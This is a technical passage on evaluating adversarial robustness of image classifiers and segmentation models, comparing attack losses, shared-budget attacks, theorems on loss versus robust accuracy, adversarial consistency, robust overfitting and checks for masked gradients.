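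However, the procedure may never finish. Suppose one image changes class only if the shared perturbation is at least 3, and another only if it is at most −2. With a target of 100%, the attack alternates between 3 and −2 forever. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the procedure isn't guaranteed to finish. They use a simpler method, taking gradient steps that raise the mean cross-entropy over small batches of images and projecting after each step.

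Because a few inputs can dominate a mean loss, Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss of each image:

clipped loss = min(cross-entropy, β)

An image whose loss exceeds the cap β has zero gradient and no longer affects the search. On ImageNet, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack on the network Inception-V3 than no cap. A correct prediction among 1,000 classes has a loss of at most 6.9, so a cap of 9 never removes an image that the network still classifies correctly, though a cap of 5 could. But a cap of 9 only limits the problem. An image at the cap adds as much to the total loss as 13 images on the boundary between two classes, and an image with a p_y of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, which is below the cap, so it keeps almost its full weight in the gradient.

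The next table compares the two methods on validation images, after ten passes through the same 5,000 training images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accumulated class changes | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1 | 69.7% | 40.7% (9,856 seconds) | 19.8% (482 seconds) |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% (6,076 seconds) | 22.5% (953 seconds) |

The clipped loss looks far more harmful here, probably in large part because it works faster. In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed 78.9% of the predictions of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), so its accuracy cannot have been much higher than 21.1% unless the perturbation corrected many mistakes. With more images and enough passes, counting class changes seems to reach about the same result as the clipped loss.

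Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy because the class-change rate also counts predictions that the perturbation corrects. This matters more for a universal perturbation than for an ordinary attack, which can skip images that are already misclassified.

### Many pixels in one image

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. An attacker tries to change 100,000 or more predictions with one perturbation, and each pixel of the perturbation can affect many of them.

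Evaluators commonly report two measures for segmentation, both based on predicted classes. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model classifies correctly. For each class, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that are in the class, assigned to it by the model, or both. The mean IoU over classes is the mIoU.

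The same number of class changes lowers the mIoU more when it removes a rare class from the prediction. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the model classifies them all correctly. If an attack turns the 10 pedestrian pixels into road, the accuracy falls to 90%. The IoU is 90/100 for road and 0 for pedestrians, so the mIoU is 45%. If the attack instead turns 10 road pixels into pedestrians, the accuracy is again 90%, but the IoUs are 80/90 and 10/20, so the mIoU is 69%.

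The usual attack raises the mean cross-entropy over all pixels. Suppose 60,000 pixels are already wrong, each with a p_y of 0.01, and 40,000 are still right, each with a p_y of 0.9. The wrong pixels have a total weight of 59,400 in the gradient and the right ones 4,000, so 94% of the weight goes to pixels where a higher loss adds no errors. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed the same imbalance in real attacks, where the loss on wrong pixels made up most of the total.

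Ignoring the wrong pixels seems the obvious remedy, but Gu and colleagues found that it does not work well, because some of those pixels become right again after a few more steps. Their attack, SegPGD, shifts the weights gradually. At step t of T, it multiplies the loss of each right pixel by 1 − λ and the loss of each wrong pixel by λ, where

λ = (t − 1) / 2T

In a run of 100 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, so only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. At step 51 it is 0.25, and correctly classified pixels have three times the weight of misclassified ones. By the last step the weights are almost equal, which helps keep misclassified pixels misclassified. In tests on eight models, SegPGD lowered the mIoU further than plain PGD did with the same number of steps.

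Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, propose three other losses:

- The masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel from the gradient throughout the attack.
- The balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This targets the mIoU, which can never exceed the average of the accuracies on each class.
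- The Jensen–Shannon loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the ideal answer, which gives the true class a probability of 1. It cannot exceed ln 2, however wrong the pixel is.

In their derivation, the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon loss with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ p_y ln(1 + 1/p_y). This factor goes to 0 as p_y does, which gives badly misclassified pixels almost no weight, even without a mask. The table shows the weight of the true class's logit for four pixels. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the overall scale doesn't affect a sign step.

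| Pixel | Cross-entropy | SegPGD with λ = 0.25 | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, p_y = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Right, p_y = 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, p_y = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, p_y = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 |

The Jensen–Shannon loss gives the most weight to pixels near the decision boundary, whether or not they are already misclassified. It therefore helps keep newly misclassified pixels from reverting to the correct class, and gives almost no weight to pixels that are misclassified by a wide margin.

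None of the four losses gives much weight to pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. *TsallisPGD* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of cross-entropy, separate from its emphasis on misclassified pixels. The attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) starts with correctly classified pixels of low confidence and then spreads to more stable ones, partly because models use the surrounding pixels to correct individual errors.

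Attacks that use plain cross-entropy can fall far short, as results for models trained with the defence DDC-AT show. On the image collection Pascal VOC, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues found that plain PGD reduced a DDC-AT model's mIoU to 28.46% after 10 steps and 10.51% after 100. Croce and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT model of the same architecture with the same budget, and masked cross-entropy reduced both its accuracy and its mIoU to 0.0%. They used 300 steps, which explains part of the gap. Even with a budget of 2/255, the masked loss reduced accuracy to 0.5% and mIoU to 0.3%.

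They also compared their losses with SegPGD and with the attack from *CosPGD* (2023), which smoothly reduces a pixel's weight as the prediction moves away from its true class. Each table entry gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, in percent, for two models of the same architecture on Pascal VOC. Each attack ran for 300 steps.

| Attack | Ordinary model, 0.5/255 | Robust model, 4/255 | Robust model, 12/255 |
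|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4, 77.2 | 92.7, 75.9 | 92.7, 75.9 |
| CosPGD | 46.9, 24.0 | 89.0, 65.6 | 56.6, 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 43.0, 18.6 | 88.7, 64.8 | 45.3, 15.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 36.7, 16.3 | 88.7, 64.9 | 38.6, 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 33.2, 13.0 | 89.2, 65.9 | 31.5, 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 37.9, 10.1 | 90.4, 67.4 | 36.9, 6.7 |
| The last three combined | 31.1, 8.6 | 88.6, 64.9 | 28.1, 5.5 |

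The mask helps most when the budget is large compared with the model's robustness. Croce and colleagues suggest that misclassified pixels are then far from the boundary and rarely become correct again, so the attack can safely ignore them. With a budget of 4/255, where the robust model still gets most pixels right and the misclassified ones lie close to the boundary, the masked loss was slightly weaker than SegPGD.

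Not all of the gain comes from the losses. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with Auto-PGD, starting at twice the budget and shrinking it in two stages, but ran SegPGD and CosPGD with a fixed step size and budget. For those two attacks, they also kept the perturbation from the step with the highest loss for each image, which may not be the step with the most wrong pixels. It is also unclear which of the two older attacks is stronger. *CosPGD* reports that its attack reduced mIoU to 0.00% after 10 steps on a network called SegFormer, which SegPGD did not achieve in 100. But SegPGD was stronger in every comparison by Croce and colleagues, who had to write their own code for both attacks.

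The choice between accuracy and mIoU changes which attack is best. On the robust model at 12/255, balancing the classes left accuracy 5.4 points higher than the plain mask did, but mIoU 3.6 points lower. Combining attacks is harder for mIoU. An evaluator can minimise accuracy by keeping the worst result for each image, but mIoU depends on pixel counts from the whole test set, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Croce and colleagues start from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after five to ten rounds.

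### One budget for a whole test set

An attacker may also choose a separate perturbation for each input under a single budget for all of them. The budget then limits the average size of the perturbations, so the attacker can perturb some inputs less and others more. This limit suits an attacker with a fixed total amount of effort, or an evaluator who wants to know how much a small average shift in the data could reduce accuracy.

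If only wrong predictions count, an input that is already misclassified needs no perturbation. Any other input should be perturbed by exactly the distance to its nearest error or left alone, because a smaller perturbation doesn't change the outcome and a larger one adds no harm. The attacker should therefore start with the input closest to an error and move on to the next closest until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget doesn't cover the next input, the attacker can perturb that input by the full distance some of the time. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the items of highest value per unit of weight and cuts the last one to fit.

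Suppose four inputs lie at distances of 0, 3, 6 and 10 from their nearest errors, and the average perturbation size may not exceed 4. The total budget is then 16. With a mean-square limit, the average squared size may not exceed 4² = 16, so the total budget is 64, and causing an error on an input uses the square of its distance.

| Distance to the nearest error | Spent with a limit on the average size | Spent with a mean-square limit |
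|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 7 (perturbed 70% of the time) | 19 (perturbed 19% of the time) |
| Total | 16 | 64 |
| Expected accuracy | 7.5% | 20.25% |

If each perturbation had its own limit of 4, the model would misclassify only the inputs at distances 0 and 3, and its accuracy would be 50%. Squaring makes distant inputs use a larger share of the budget, so a limit on the mean square protects the model better than a limit on the average size.

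An attacker who wanted the largest total cross-entropy would divide the same budget differently. Suppose there are two classes, each unit of perturbation lowers the margin by 1, and the input that is already wrong starts with a margin of −1. With a total budget of 16 and one perturbation per input, the attacker does best to use the whole budget on that input. This raises the total loss by 15.7 and leaves the accuracy at 75%, whereas the plan in the table raises the expected total loss by only 1.8.

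The knapsack also covers errors that do unequal harm. If an error on the most distant input did 20 times as much harm as any other, perturbing that input would do 20/10 = 2 units of harm per unit of budget, compared with 1/3 and 1/6 for the other two. The attacker should then perturb it first, although its prediction is the hardest to change.

For a neural network, nobody knows the exact distances, so Le and colleagues split the attack into two stages. They first collect several candidate perturbations for each image, then choose among them for the whole test set at once. The second stage is a linear program because the expected number of errors and the budget used are both weighted sums of the shares given to each candidate, so a computer can find the best shares exactly. At most one image needs to be split between two candidates, just as only the last item in the knapsack may need to be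 split.

They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 84.59% and limited the mean squared max norm of the perturbations to (8/255)². W-PGD, an earlier gradient attack for average budgets, reduced accuracy to 46.71% when each image received the single perturbation that the attack returned. Reallocating the budget over W-PGD's candidate perturbations reduced it to 31.42%.

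Reallocation accounts for only part of the 15-point gain. The reallocated version also had candidates that W-PGD found with four times the budget, and the team had used 12 rounds of bisection to move successful candidates back towards the original image, so each error used less of the budget. In a separate test over four attacks and three datasets, bisection lowered the mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points under the two kinds of average limit.

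Their own search looks directly for the nearest error. For each of the three highest-scoring wrong classes, it takes up to 16 steps of 2/255 that raise that class's logit relative to the true class's. It stops at the first error and uses bisection to locate the boundary between the last two points. It then keeps the closest error over the three classes. With these candidates, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 25.19%. The table shows the accuracy after reallocation for each source of candidates.

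| Source of candidates | Limit on the average size | Mean-square limit | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-error search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 4 |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 5 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 2 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 104 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 19.97% | 36.42% | 5 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 24.80% | 40.59% | 5 |

AutoAttack found the most errors on this model when every image had the same limit, but it came only fourth with a shared budget. An attack with a fixed limit per image can stop at any error within that limit, whereas a shared budget favours the errors that need the smallest perturbations. With the mean-square limit, the nearest-error search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 models, counting ties on one CIFAR-10 model where every attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It was less dominant when the limit was on the average perturbation size, and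 the minimum-margin attack did slightly better on average on CIFAR-100.

These accuracies are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, even when the budgets are numerically equal. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison kept 73.82% accuracy under the minimum-margin attack with a limit of 8/255 on each image, but only 42.57% under the nearest-error search with a mean-square limit of the same size. The shared budget allows the nearest-error search to change some images by up to 32/255, which a person would be much more likely to notice.

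## Ranking models by loss or by robust accuracy

The two measures can disagree about models as well as about perturbations. Suppose an evaluator attacks two binary classifiers, P and Q, and keeps the most harmful perturbation of each of ten inputs. With two classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also has the lowest margin, so the choice is the same by either criterion. Under attack, P classifies all ten inputs correctly, with a loss of 0.65 on each. Q classifies nine correctly, with a loss of 0.01 on each, and misclassifies the tenth, with a loss of 3.

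| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean loss | Mean loss, each capped at ln 2 | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.09 |
| Q | 90% | 0.309 | 0.078 | 3.8 |

P makes no mistakes but gives the true class a probability of only 0.52. Q gives it 0.99 on nine inputs and 0.05 on the tenth, so Q has the lower mean loss despite its mistake. Capping the loss helped when a few huge losses dominated the mean, but here it widens the gap, because Q's advantage comes from its confident right answers. Using the margin instead of the loss does not help either. Some of P's high loss comes from the scale of its logits, since multiplying them by 50 would cut its mean loss to 0.012 without changing any predictions.

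A low worst-case loss does guarantee a low error rate, because cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. For Q the bound is 45%, which is not very useful, but a model with a mean worst-case loss of 0.01 can be wrong on at most 1.4% of inputs.

### Which losses always keep the order

Le and colleagues prove a theorem about which losses always rank models in the same order as robust accuracy. "Always" here means for every finite test set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers. The only such losses have the form

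loss = b_y + a × (0-1 loss)

where a is positive and b_y is a constant that may depend on the true class y. The constants make no difference to a ranking, because perturbations do not change the true class and so every model pays the same total. The theorem holds both for a separate limit on each perturbation and for a limit on the average size.

The proof mixes right and wrong outputs in proportions that make the ranking by loss disagree with the ranking by robust accuracy. For the rankings to agree on a test set with one input, every wrong output must have a higher loss than every right one. Suppose that two right outputs have losses of 0.01 and 0.65, and that a wrong output has a loss of 3. One model has a loss of 0.65 on every input. Another gives the wrong output on a share λ of the inputs and has a loss of 0.01 on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.01 + 2.99λ. As long as λ is below 21%,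 the second model has the lower loss although it makes more errors. P and Q are this pair with λ = 10%. Ruling out all such pairs requires every right output to have the same loss.

Wrong outputs must also have equal losses for the two rankings to agree. Suppose right outputs have a loss of 0 and two wrong outputs have losses of 1 and 3. A model that makes the lower-loss mistake on 60% of inputs has a mean loss of 0.6, while a model that makes the higher-loss mistake on 40% has a mean loss of 1.2. The first model has the lower loss but is right on only 40% of inputs, compared with 60% for the second. If the lower-loss mistakes are on cats and the higher-loss ones on dogs, the same arithmetic shows that a mistake must add the same loss for every class. The clinic's weighted count of missed malignancies and false alarms therefore fails the condition, as it should, because it is meant to differ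 from a plain count.

To extend the argument to perturbations, Le and colleagues place the inputs far apart and give each model a constant output in a region around each input. If each perturbation is limited in size, none can change an output, so the worst-case loss equals the clean loss and the earlier argument applies. If the budget limits only the average size, a small share of the inputs can move further, but wider spacing makes that share as small as necessary. The two rankings therefore disagree because a graded loss is averaged over inputs, and they would disagree even without an attacker.

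### How large a reversal can be

A second theorem by Le and colleagues shows how far the two rankings can disagree. It applies to any loss for which some right outputs have a lower loss than every wrong output, while the losses of other right outputs equal or come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss of a wrong output. Cross-entropy qualifies because right outputs have losses from 0 up to ln K and wrong ones start at ln 2. The hinge loss, the margin and the DLR loss also qualify. For any of these losses and any positive budget, there is a test set on which one model has a robust accuracy of 100%, another has a robust accuracy as close to 0% as we like, and the second has the lower worst-case loss.

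With two classes, such a reversal needs very precisely chosen probabilities. Suppose that, under attack, one model is right on all 100 inputs and gives the true class a probability of 0.501 each time, for a mean loss of 0.691. Another model is wrong on 99 inputs, where it gives the true class 0.499, and right on the last, where it gives 0.999. Its mean loss is lower, at 0.688. A tiny change to either model would make the two rankings agree again.

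Rankings by loss and by robust accuracy can disagree much more when there are more classes. In the 1,000-class example based on Robey and colleagues, the right prediction had a loss of 6.81 and the wrong one 0.69, so a model that is right on every input can have almost ten times the loss of a model that is always wrong.

### Reversals among trained networks

Le and colleagues looked for reversals by comparing the ResNet-18 from their budget experiments with eight other pretrained CIFAR-10 models. For each model, they computed the highest error rate and, separately, the highest mean cross-entropy they could reach with the same candidate perturbations. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under each of the three kinds of budget. The candidates came from the nearest-error search, which stops just past the class boundary,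 so the cross-entropy figures are probably well below the true worst case.

They also present a total reversal for each of the eight pairs, in which the model with the lower loss has an error rate of 100% and the other has 0%. But each of these test sets is a single image that they chose to produce the reversal. One model misclassifies the clean image with a fairly low loss. The other has a higher loss but classifies the image correctly, both clean and under every candidate perturbation. For both models, none of the perturbations raises the loss above that of the clean image, so they do not affect the result.

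The theorems do not estimate how often loss and robust accuracy rank real models differently, because their proofs need only one exception and use functions that training is unlikely to produce. One reversal in eight comparisons, all with the same reference model, is not a good estimate either. Reversals are probably most common between models with similar robust accuracy but different confidence. However, the two models in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* had similar losses under attack but substantially different robust accuracies, which suggests that the loss can also be a poor guide to larger differences.

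### Whether minimising the loss minimises the error

A loss that ranks mediocre models in the wrong order can still be useful for training, as long as the models with the lowest loss also have the lowest error. Adversarial consistency is the exact version of this condition. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose worst-case surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has a worst-case error that approaches its lowest possible value.

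The main results are for two classes, labelled + and −. The classifier computes one score, whose sign determines the predicted class. The margin is the score for an input of class + and the negated score for an input of class −. The loss is a function φ of the margin m, and for cross-entropy, φ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)).

Cross-entropy and many other convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker, but no convex loss is consistent when an attacker can perturb the inputs. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a counterexample, adapted from earlier work, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. The inputs are spread evenly over a ball, and both classes are equally likely at every point. The perturbation budget is as large as the ball's diameter, so the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. The best possible classifier predicts the same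 class everywhere and is wrong half the time. The lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.6931, which a score of 0 everywhere achieves.

Suppose a classifier's score is 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves every input of class − to the centre and every input of class + away from it, so the classifier is always wrong.

| n | Worst-case cross-entropy | Worst-case error |
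|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3133 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.7444 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6982 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.6936 | 100% |

As n grows, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at twice its minimum. This happens because the scores get so close to 0 that their signs, which determine every prediction, hardly affect the loss.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only way in which consistency can fail. They assume that φ is continuous, never negative and never increasing, and that it tends to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when some number α satisfies

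½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

When both classes are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. A convex loss cannot meet this condition, because its average over α and −α is never below its value at 0.

The ρ-margin loss does meet it. This loss is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. At a score of 0 the loss is 1 for both classes, while at a score of ρ it is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, an average of ½. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a bound for this loss. If a classifier's worst-case ρ-margin loss is within 0.05 of the lowest possible value, its worst-case error is within five percentage points of the lowest possible error. But the ρ-margin loss, like the 0-1 loss, is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so its gradient is zero on misclassified examples and can't guide training to correct them.

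### Corrections and disputes about consistency

Earlier work on this question was corrected several times. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proved that, for linear classifiers with a Euclidean budget, no convex loss is "calibrated" for all distributions. In this literature, "calibrated" means consistent at each input taken separately, and doesn't refer to the match between confidence and accuracy. When the two classes are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near 0, where an attacker can most easily change the prediction. In one example with a budget of 0.1, the best classifier under a convex loss left 10.4% of the points within the attacker's reach, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex loss.

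The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper defined calibration incorrectly and stated that calibration always implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample to this implication, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge in a corrigendum. The corrigendum rewrites the whole paper, but the main results still hold. It adds that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of the more likely class exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount at every input. Awasthi and colleagues also found conditions under which calibrated losses are consistent for linear classifiers.

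*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) allows any classifier, not just linear ones, and objects to how Bao, Awasthi and their colleagues treated a score of exactly 0. Both groups had counted it as wrong for both classes. Suppose there is only one input and both classes are equally likely. A score of 0 then minimises every convex loss, but under this rule it is always wrong, while predicting either class would be wrong only half the time. Convex losses would therefore be inconsistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical results. Meunier and colleagues instead assign a score of 0 to one of the classes. Convex losses still fail under attack with their rule, so the dispute affects the proofs more than the conclusion.

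Meunier and colleagues also showed that the ordinary sigmoid loss is not calibrated, even though it is not convex, and that shifting it sideways makes it calibrated. The shifted loss is 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)) with a positive τ. With τ = 1, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of 0 and approaches 0.5 for very large positive or negative scores. Without the shift, the average loss is 0.5 at every score, so minimizing it does not discourage scores near 0. They could not prove that the shifted losses are consistent, but Frank and Niles-Weed did so a year later.

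Meunier and colleagues prove an exception for convex losses. If some classifier has a worst-case error of zero, any loss that is calibrated without an attacker, including cross-entropy, is also adversarially consistent. This exception may describe photographs better than the counterexample does. A perturbation too small for a person to notice should not change whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, so some classifier could in principle classify nearly every perturbed photograph correctly. Frank (2026), whose work Le and colleagues cite, covers the intermediate cases by characterising when a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution.

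All these definitions let training use the exact data distribution, so they don't cover failures caused by learning from a limited number of examples.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, the loss on held-out data can rise while the error keeps falling, as it did in the long training run by Soudry and colleagues. An evaluator who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss would then lose some accuracy. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the error on perturbed test images reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbed, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling. The loss on perturbed test images also climbed, so the model got worse by both measures.

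They found this pattern on four image datasets and with both max-norm and Euclidean budgets. None of the usual remedies for overfitting, used alone, improved much on early stopping. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also reached about the same robust accuracy as nearly all the newer methods at the time. A ranking of training methods can therefore depend on which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the evaluator tests.

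Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of a surrogate. Their BETA training replaces PGD with the BETA attack but still lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbation the attack returns. The table gives the resulting models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74% | 39.90% | 6.84 points |
| BETA | 45.67% | 45.39% | 0.28 points |

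BETA training almost eliminated the fall. It led PGD training by 5.5 points at the last checkpoint but trailed it by 1.1 at the best checkpoint. A developer who can save checkpoints and test them on held-out images would therefore do slightly better with PGD, and with less computation, because BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class. The result fits the explanation by Robey and colleagues, but a model that learns more slowly from its training perturbations would also overfit less by the end of a run of fixed length.

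### What a graded measure can predict

Robust accuracy also has a weakness as a basis for ranking, because an attack may greatly overestimate it for some models and get it nearly right for others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image model ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under a 10-step PGD attack but only 8.4% under a 200-step attack. For another model, DINO ViT-S/16, that share fell by only 2.0 percentage points under the stronger attack. The longer attack took about 19 times as much computing time, so it would help to know in advance which models need it.

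Huang and colleagues predict this from margins that an evaluator can record during the weak attack. For each image that the model classifies correctly when clean, they fix the rival class and record four numbers:

- M is the margin on the clean image.
- L is the largest fall in the margin that its gradient predicts within the budget, which is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient.
- D₁ is the actual fall after a single step that uses the whole budget.
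- D₁₀ is the largest fall that the 10-step attack or the single step achieves.

The quantity they use for prediction is the drift:

drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

Dividing by L makes the drift independent of the scale of the logits. Two more ratios complete the description. The slack is M/L, and the shortfall is (L − D₁)/L, the part of the predicted fall that the single step failed to deliver. Together they give the margin after the attack:

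(M − D₁₀) / L = slack + shortfall − 1 − drift

Here are two made-up images that survive the weak attack by the same margin.

| Image | M | L | D₁ | D₁₀ | Margin after 10 steps | Shortfall | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

On the first image, the single step produced most of the harm. On the second, it produced little, and most of the harm came from later steps. Measurements on 600 real perturbations confirm that high drift comes almost entirely from movement away from the direction of the first gradient. When such movement has already increased the harm, a longer search is more likely to find an error.

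Huang and colleagues tested this on 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder to recognise 100 classes, and attacked 994 images with a Euclidean budget of 0.25. For each encoder, they measured the collapse, the fall in the share of surviving predictions between the 10-step and the 200-step attack. They then ranked the encoders by collapse and by various measures from the 10-step attack, and compared the rankings using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

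| Measure from the weak attack | Rank correlation with the collapse |
|---|---|
| Share of predictions that survive | −0.006 |
| Median slack | −0.020 |
| Median of drift minus shortfall | −0.013 |
| Median of D₁₀ − D₁, not divided by L | +0.580 |
| Median drift | +0.811 |

Suppose an evaluator can run the strong attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders and wants to find as many as possible of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. The 11 encoders with the highest drift all lose that much, but only 5 of the 11 with the highest survival under the weak attack do, about as many as a random choice would find.

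The correlation was similar with a max-norm budget (+0.819), with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy as the attack (+0.833), and on 11 encoders outside the original pool (+0.882). But related encoders tend to behave alike, and an analysis that allowed for this gave a wide 95% interval for the main correlation, from 0.42 to 0.95.

This is good evidence that one graded measure contains information that a count of surviving predictions lacks. It is not evidence for graded measures in general, because slack is also graded and predicted nothing, and the comparison did not include cross-entropy. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to class-based measures, because drift compares two attacks while the survival rate comes from only one. The obvious class-based counterpart to drift is the fall in survival between the single-step and 10-step attacks, which was not among the predictors. Survival under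 the weak attack may also predict survival under the strong one better than its correlation of −0.006 with the difference between the two survival rates suggests.

Drift has been useful for predicting collapse in models without adversarial training. Four adversarially trained encoders did not collapse at the same budget, so drift could not be tested as a predictor on them. Yet small differences in robust accuracy usually decide how adversarially trained models rank.

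Drift alone can also rank models wrongly. Huang and colleagues retrained parts of the Swin-B encoder with two methods and measured each result with a 50-step attack. The first method, which makes the model more nearly linear around each image, cut the median drift by 1.015 and raised the share of predictions that survived the attack by 7.5 points. Their own method, which lowers the drift while protecting the slack, cut the drift by only 0.541 but raised survival by 25.7 points. The first method had also reduced the median slack by 0.601, which offset most of its reduction in drift.

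## Checking and reporting an evaluation

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is faulty, and the measured robust accuracy looks the same in both cases. Faulty attacks are common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. An evaluator who records both the loss and the predicted class for every input is more likely to notice a faulty attack and find the cause.

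### Four outcomes of an attack

For an input that the classifier gets right when clean, an attack can end in four ways.

| Loss | Predicted class | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Unchanged | Masked gradients, or real robustness | Rescale the logits, then try a gradient-free attack |
| Up | Unchanged | A misaligned objective, or harm spread over many wrong classes | Search on the margin, then for each wrong class separately |
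| Flat | Changed | A class boundary close to the clean input | Measure the clean margin and the distance to the boundary |
| Up | Changed | A successful attack | Check that the perturbation is within the budget |

A perfectly flat loss is suspicious, because even a robust classifier usually loses a little confidence under attack. The evaluator should first count the gradient coordinates that are exactly zero. The margin is also worth checking, because it can shrink while the loss looks flat. In a two-class model, the cross-entropy rises by only 0.00005 when the margin falls from 20 to 10.

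If the loss rises but the predicted class stays the same, the evaluator should check where the lost probability went. Suppose a ten-class model's probability for the true class falls from 0.90 to 0.30. If the nine wrong classes now have about 0.08 each, none is close to overtaking the true class. If one wrong class has 0.29, a few more attack steps or a margin objective will probably change the prediction.

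When an attack makes a correct prediction wrong, it causes a full error even if the loss barely rises. With two classes, the loss rises by only 0.04 when the true class's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. With three classes, the loss can even fall. If the probabilities go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.45, 0.55 and 0, and the first class is the true one, the prediction becomes wrong while the loss drops from 0.92 to 0.80. But if nearly all of an attack's successes come with little or no rise in loss, the model may have very small logits.

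When a perturbation both raises the loss and changes the predicted class, no further diagnosis is needed. One valid perturbation proves that the classifier can fail on that input, however the attack found it.

### Tests for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were incorrect, random, or too small or too large to use. Attacks designed to get around these problems cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other.

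"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five warning signs of masked gradients. In four of them, a weaker search does as well as or better than a stronger one: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, random sampling finds errors that a gradient search misses, or a larger perturbation budget produces no more errors than a smaller one. The fifth sign is that an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs.

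The simplest test is to repeat the attack with the logits multiplied and divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Rescaling doesn't change any prediction, so if the measured robust accuracy falls, the earlier figure was too high. Both directions are necessary because the attack needed smaller logits on the Atzmon model and larger ones on GAIRAT.

Swapping the objective can have an even larger effect. The 89-point shortfall of cross-entropy mentioned earlier came from a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues.

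Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack finds no additional errors. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks to need 100 to 1,000 steps. They also recommend trying several step sizes and at least ten random starts. The ViT-B/16 encoder lost most of its apparent robustness between 10 and 200 steps, so doubling the number of steps would have revealed more errors unless its accuracy happened to level off for a while.

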